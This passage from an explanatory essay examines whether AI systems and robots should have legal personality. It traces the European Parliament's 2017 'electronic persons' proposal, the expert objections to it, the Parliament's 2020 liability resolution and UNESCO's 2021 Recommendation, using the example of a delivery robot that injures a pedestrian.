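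Uvarkin is more persuasive about companies. Like Karliuk, he says that a company's will always comes from human beings, so company law is no precedent for a legal person without any humans in it. He also argues that a liable AI system would need property separate from that of its developer or operator. Lawmakers can already use companies to separate property and attach liability to it. A new kind of legal person would duplicate the company and might free the people who really caused the harm from liability.

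In *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, the independent researcher Karsten Brensing (2026) tries to use company law to support legal personality for AI. Brensing proposes that an advanced AI system should act through an operating company with a defined purpose. A holding company under human control would own the operating company and could veto its decisions or shut the system down. Brensing quotes Hadfield and Koh, who say that AI agents that can be sued would need assets in their own name that a court could seize. The operating company would hold those assets. A pilot with limited companies in the EU is in preparation.

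Joanna Bryson and two co-authors warned in 2017 that legal personality for AI systems could shield the people behind them. Brensing answers that the holding company would keep formal liability, and that courts can "pierce the corporate veil", disregarding a company's separate status and making its owners pay. But courts normally do this only in exceptional cases, such as when someone has used a company to evade legal obligations. If the grocer's robot operated through a company with €12,000 and the grocer had done nothing improper, the pedestrian might not get the other €18,000. A binding guarantee from the holding company would solve this, but she would then be relying on the holding company's money. The company in this scheme is a legal person, as companies already are, but it is less clear that the AI system inside it becomes one.

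Alexander and colleagues think that much of the debate confuses two kinds of legal person. The law creates "fictional" persons, such as companies, for legal purposes and can abolish them. It recognises "non-fictional" persons, such as human beings, because of what they already are. Karliuk's examples include both. Parliament invented a status for the Whanganui River, whereas slaves were people whom the law had wrongly refused to recognise. It makes sense to ask whether a company-like status would be useful, but recognition of the second kind depends on what the being is entitled to.

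The three authors conclude that the AI systems of 2025 should remain objects, because treating them as persons would cause more legal confusion than it removed. For some future systems that are much more like humans, they tentatively favour the second kind of personality and consider company-like personality a poor fit. One of their reasons is that people may want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance, which they cannot do with an object. An inheritance would give a robot some money of its own. Without one, a robot with all the rights of a human being might, like many people, still be unable to pay the pedestrian €30,000.

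## What became of the European Parliament's "electronic persons" proposal?

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted a resolution asking the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons". The resolution was not binding. According to a press release from the Parliament, the Commission could decline to act on it as long as it gave reasons. The release gives the vote as 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, while the Parliament's database entry *Civil law rules on robotics* gives it as 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions.

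### Paragraph 59(f)

In paragraph 59 of its *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine six possible solutions when it assessed the impact of a future law on liability. The phrase "electronic persons" appears in the sixth, and the first five concern compensation for damage. Producers or owners might have to insure their robots, as car owners do. A compensation fund could pay when no insurance covered the damage. Manufacturers, programmers, owners and users who paid into the fund could have limited liability in return. There could be one fund for all smart robots or one for each category. Each robot could also have a registration number that anyone could use to look up its fund, the contributors and any limit on liability for damage to property.

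The sixth solution is a new status in law, which robots would receive only "in the long run". It would make the most advanced autonomous machines, and perhaps others, "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The Parliament added that the status might also apply where robots make autonomous decisions or deal with third parties independently, which would fit a robot that negotiates contracts on its own.

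The proposal committed nobody to much. In paragraph 56, the Parliament said that, at least for now, a human and not a robot must be responsible. It also formally requested a directive, with an annex setting out what it should contain. The annex includes compulsory insurance and a back-up fund, but no legal status for robots.

The original draft went further than the text Parliament adopted. Mady Delvaux, a social democrat from Luxembourg, was the member in charge of it. In *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, Delvaux (2016) proposed electronic persons with "specific rights and obligations", without the words "in the long run", which members added before the vote. She also proposed that other parties should bear less responsibility the more a robot could learn or act alone. Members dropped this rule before the vote, though it would have done the most to reduce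 the liability of the people responsible for a sophisticated robot. The adopted text almost reverses it, since greater autonomy and longer training now increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer.

### What Karliuk reports

Karliuk calls the resolution the EU's first step towards regulating AI and notes that it is not binding. He summarises its definition of a smart robot, a register that an EU agency would manage, and the choice between strict liability and a "risk-management approach". Under the latter, the person who was able to minimise the risk is liable, even if that person was not negligent. He adds that liability should be proportionate to the instructions a robot receives and to its autonomy, and that compulsory insurance and a compensation fund could complement these rules.

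The rule on proportion is of limited help when a robot learns by itself. If the grocer's staff spent weeks walking the delivery robot along its routes, their training would increase the grocer's responsibility. But the Parliament also warned against confusing skills that someone has taught a robot with skills that it has picked up by itself, and it did not say who is responsible for a shortcut that the robot found on its own. Karliuk worries about exactly this case, yet he reports the rule without mentioning the gap. He also describes the insurance as being for robot users, whereas the Parliament had producers or owners in mind.

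Karliuk does not mention electronic persons, which is odd in an article that asks whether robots could be legal persons. He most likely worked from a summary of the resolution, since the English version of his article quotes several sentences about liability that are not in the resolution. His remarks on direct liability respond to Hage, not to the Parliament.

The RIAC working paper that contains Karliuk's Russian text also discusses the clause two pages before his chapter begins, in N. M. Markotkin's chapter on automation and jobs. Markotkin writes that the Parliament rejected a tax on robots but approved the resolution, and that the resolution provides for giving robots the status of legal persons. This describes a question for the Commission as a decision. It also uses the Russian term for companies and similar bodies, although the Parliament had a new status in mind.

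### The case for the clause

In the preamble to its resolution, the Parliament argued that once robots make autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would not be enough, because they would not identify who has to compensate the victim.

Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, reported that supporters, including some manufacturers, also argued that the status would let owners insure each robot individually. They said it would put robots on a par with companies, without giving them human rights or letting them marry. Stefania Lucchetti, a corporate lawyer in Milan, argued that holding the manufacturer or owner liable would no longer work for fully autonomous machines. Supporters also suggested that a robot could pay into a compulsory insurance scheme from wealth it accumulated during its "existence".

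Individual insurance is a poor reason for the clause, because the Parliament's list already included it without requiring a new legal status. Karliuk objects to the comparison with companies because human beings act for a company. A stronger argument is that a victim may be unable to find a responsible human, and the clause's opponents mostly focused on this argument.

### The committee's study and the open letter

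The Parliament had heard the main objections before it voted. In an October 2016 study for its legal affairs committee, the French law lecturer Nathalie Nevejans called the idea of robot personality "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate". Members kept the clause anyway, as Out-Law News' *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws* noted.

Nevejans argued that the electronic person would be a fiction that adds nothing if a human acts for the robot, and that if no human does, lawmakers would be treating a machine without consciousness or will as a legal actor. She thought this was impossible and likely to remain so for a long time. She added that insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively.

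The first half of the dilemma would also count against legal personality for companies. A company is a fiction with people behind it too, but it is useful because it can hold assets and people can sue it. The point about compensation is much harder to answer, since victims mainly need somebody to pay.

She also warned that robots might claim rights. An agricultural robot might demand leave, she wrote, and a care robot might want a salary before it looked after anyone. This was a fair response to the draft, which referred to "specific rights and obligations", but it applies less to the adopted clause, which mentions only paying for damage. An electronic person would still need some rights, such as the right to own the money it paid with. Companies have that right too, and it has not led to them claiming workers' rights such as leave.

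In spring 2018 Nevejans took the argument to the Commission in an open letter. It had 156 signatories from 14 countries when Delcker wrote about it in April. By 8 June it had 257, according to *Legal Status of Robots* (2018), a RENFORCE Blog post by one of the signatories. Nevejans was behind both the study and the letter, so they are not independent assessments, though the signatories included experts in AI, robotics and ethics as well as law.

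Hansens, in *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, reports that the signatories thought the proposal overestimated robots, relied too much on science fiction and wrongly assumed that nobody could prove liability. They also objected to the available models of legal personality. A status modelled on natural persons would give robots rights, which they considered contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. A status modelled on companies, or on the trust in English law, would still need human beings to run it. Euronews (2018) quotes their conclusion that creating electronic persons would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic".

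Some of them also suspected that manufacturers would benefit most. Nevejans told Delcker that personality would erase manufacturers' responsibility. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of robotics at Sheffield, called the Parliament's position "a slimy way of manufacturers getting out of their responsibility". The fear is reasonable if a robot's liability would replace the manufacturer's, but the clause leaves that open. Another option on the same list, limited liability for manufacturers who pay into a fund, would have helped them more directly without requiring electronic persons.

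Delvaux replied that the experts had read only part of her report. She said the Parliament had asked the Commission only to study the status, and that she preferred the risk-management approach. She had told Delcker that she was not sure the status was a good idea, although she was "more and more convinced" that existing law was inadequate for self-learning machines. She said her main aim had been to start a public debate.

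Lawyers also discussed practical difficulties with the proposal at a seminar in Utrecht that May. Sybe de Vries questioned whether the EU had the power to give robots legal personality. The EU can harmonise national laws for the internal market, but it would be difficult to create an entirely new civil law regime for robots on that basis.

Another problem was the Parliament's definition of autonomy, which required a robot to take decisions and carry them out independently of external control or influence. RENFORCE Blog points out that even the Game of Life, a mathematical game in which cells live or die by a few fixed rules, could count as "taking decisions". But no robot is free of its builders' influence. The definition could therefore include almost every program or exclude every robot, depending on which half a court took literally.

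### The Parliament's answer in 2020

The Commission never proposed the status. A group of experts advising it on liability concluded in November 2019 that autonomous systems did not need legal personality. On 20 October 2020 the Parliament came to the same conclusion in its *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence*. The vote was 626 to 25, with 40 abstentions, according to the Parliament's own summary.

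Members accepted that it could be very difficult, or even impossible, to trace a harmful act by an AI system back to a particular human input or design decision, which was the problem that had led to the clause. But the harm nearly always results from someone building, deploying or interfering with the system. The law can therefore hold the people who create, maintain or control the risk liable without identifying the decision that went wrong.

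The Parliament's solution is a better answer than the open letter's because it works even if nobody can ever reconstruct why the robot turned into the pedestrian's path. The signatories denied that liability was impossible to prove. They may be right about most accidents, but that is hard to guarantee for all of them.

The Parliament wanted a regulation focused on two kinds of operators. A "frontend" operator has some control over the risk of running a system and benefits from its operation, as the grocer does with his delivery robot. A "backend" operator continuously defines the features of the technology and supplies data and support, as a company running the robot's navigation service would. They would be jointly and severally liable to the pedestrian and would then divide the cost according to how much control each had over the risk.

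The Parliament proposed strict liability for high-risk autonomous systems, which would be named in an exhaustive list that the Commission would review at least every six months. Karliuk had objected to the Russian rule on sources of increased danger because it was hard to tell which AI systems it covered. A list would remove most of that uncertainty for courts and insurers, though someone would still have to decide whether to include a small pavement robot.

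The regulation never became law. The Commission chose instead to revise the Product Liability Directive and to propose the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. Neither text makes an AI system itself liable.

In its 2020 resolution, the Parliament considered legal personality "not necessary" for dealing with liability, which leaves open whether it might be useful for something else. The Parliament went further in a resolution on intellectual property from the same day, specifying that AI should not have legal personality, as Lexgo's *European Parliament proposal for a future oriented civil liability framework* notes. Papakonstantinou and de Hert (2020), in *Refusing to award legal personality to AI*, argued that the Parliament had got it wrong, and asked when lawmakers should write new law and when they should adapt the legal tools they have.

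### UNESCO's Recommendation and Karliuk's part in it

UNESCO went further in its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which its member states adopted in November 2021. The Recommendation advises governments not to give AI systems legal personality. Governments should also ensure they can always attribute responsibility to "physical persons or to existing legal entities". The word "existing" rules out a new status such as the electronic person, but a company that runs an AI system can still be liable. Like the Parliament's resolutions, the Recommendation is not binding.

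Karliuk's publications include a working document toward a draft of the Recommendation, but what is known about the drafting doesn't support the inference that he had left the question of personality open in 2018 and answered it by 2021.

UNESCO's General Conference commissioned the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2019. An expert group wrote the first version online between late March and early May 2020. According to a notice in UNESCO's *Draft text of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), the text does not necessarily represent the views of member states. The group was to revise it until early September, taking account of a consultation in June and July. Experts nominated by member states then met to negotiate the text in April and June 2021. Around 300 participants from 102 states took part, according to UNESCO's *Final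 Report of the Rapporteur* (2021).

The wording changed between drafts, even in the preamble. In a revised draft from UNESCO (2020), attention to ethical concerns was supposed to stimulate "new and responsible practices of research and innovation". UNESCO's *Draft Recommendation on the Ethics of AI* (2021), which the states' experts approved in June, has "ethically-conducted research and innovation" instead and adds "fundamental freedoms" beside human rights. After so many small edits, nobody can attribute a sentence to one drafter without a record of who wrote it.

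No known document shows what Karliuk contributed, or whether he worked on the personality clause at all. Even if he drafted it, that would be weak evidence of his own opinion, because people who draft for an international organisation have to write what its members can agree on. Karliuk stated in a 2023 disclaimer that his opinions were not necessarily UNESCO's, so UNESCO's text can't be assumed to express them.

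Karliuk had also held no firm position, so he could have supported UNESCO's clause without changing his mind about anything he wrote in 2018. He could equally have helped to draft it while still thinking that lawmakers might one day need to reconsider.
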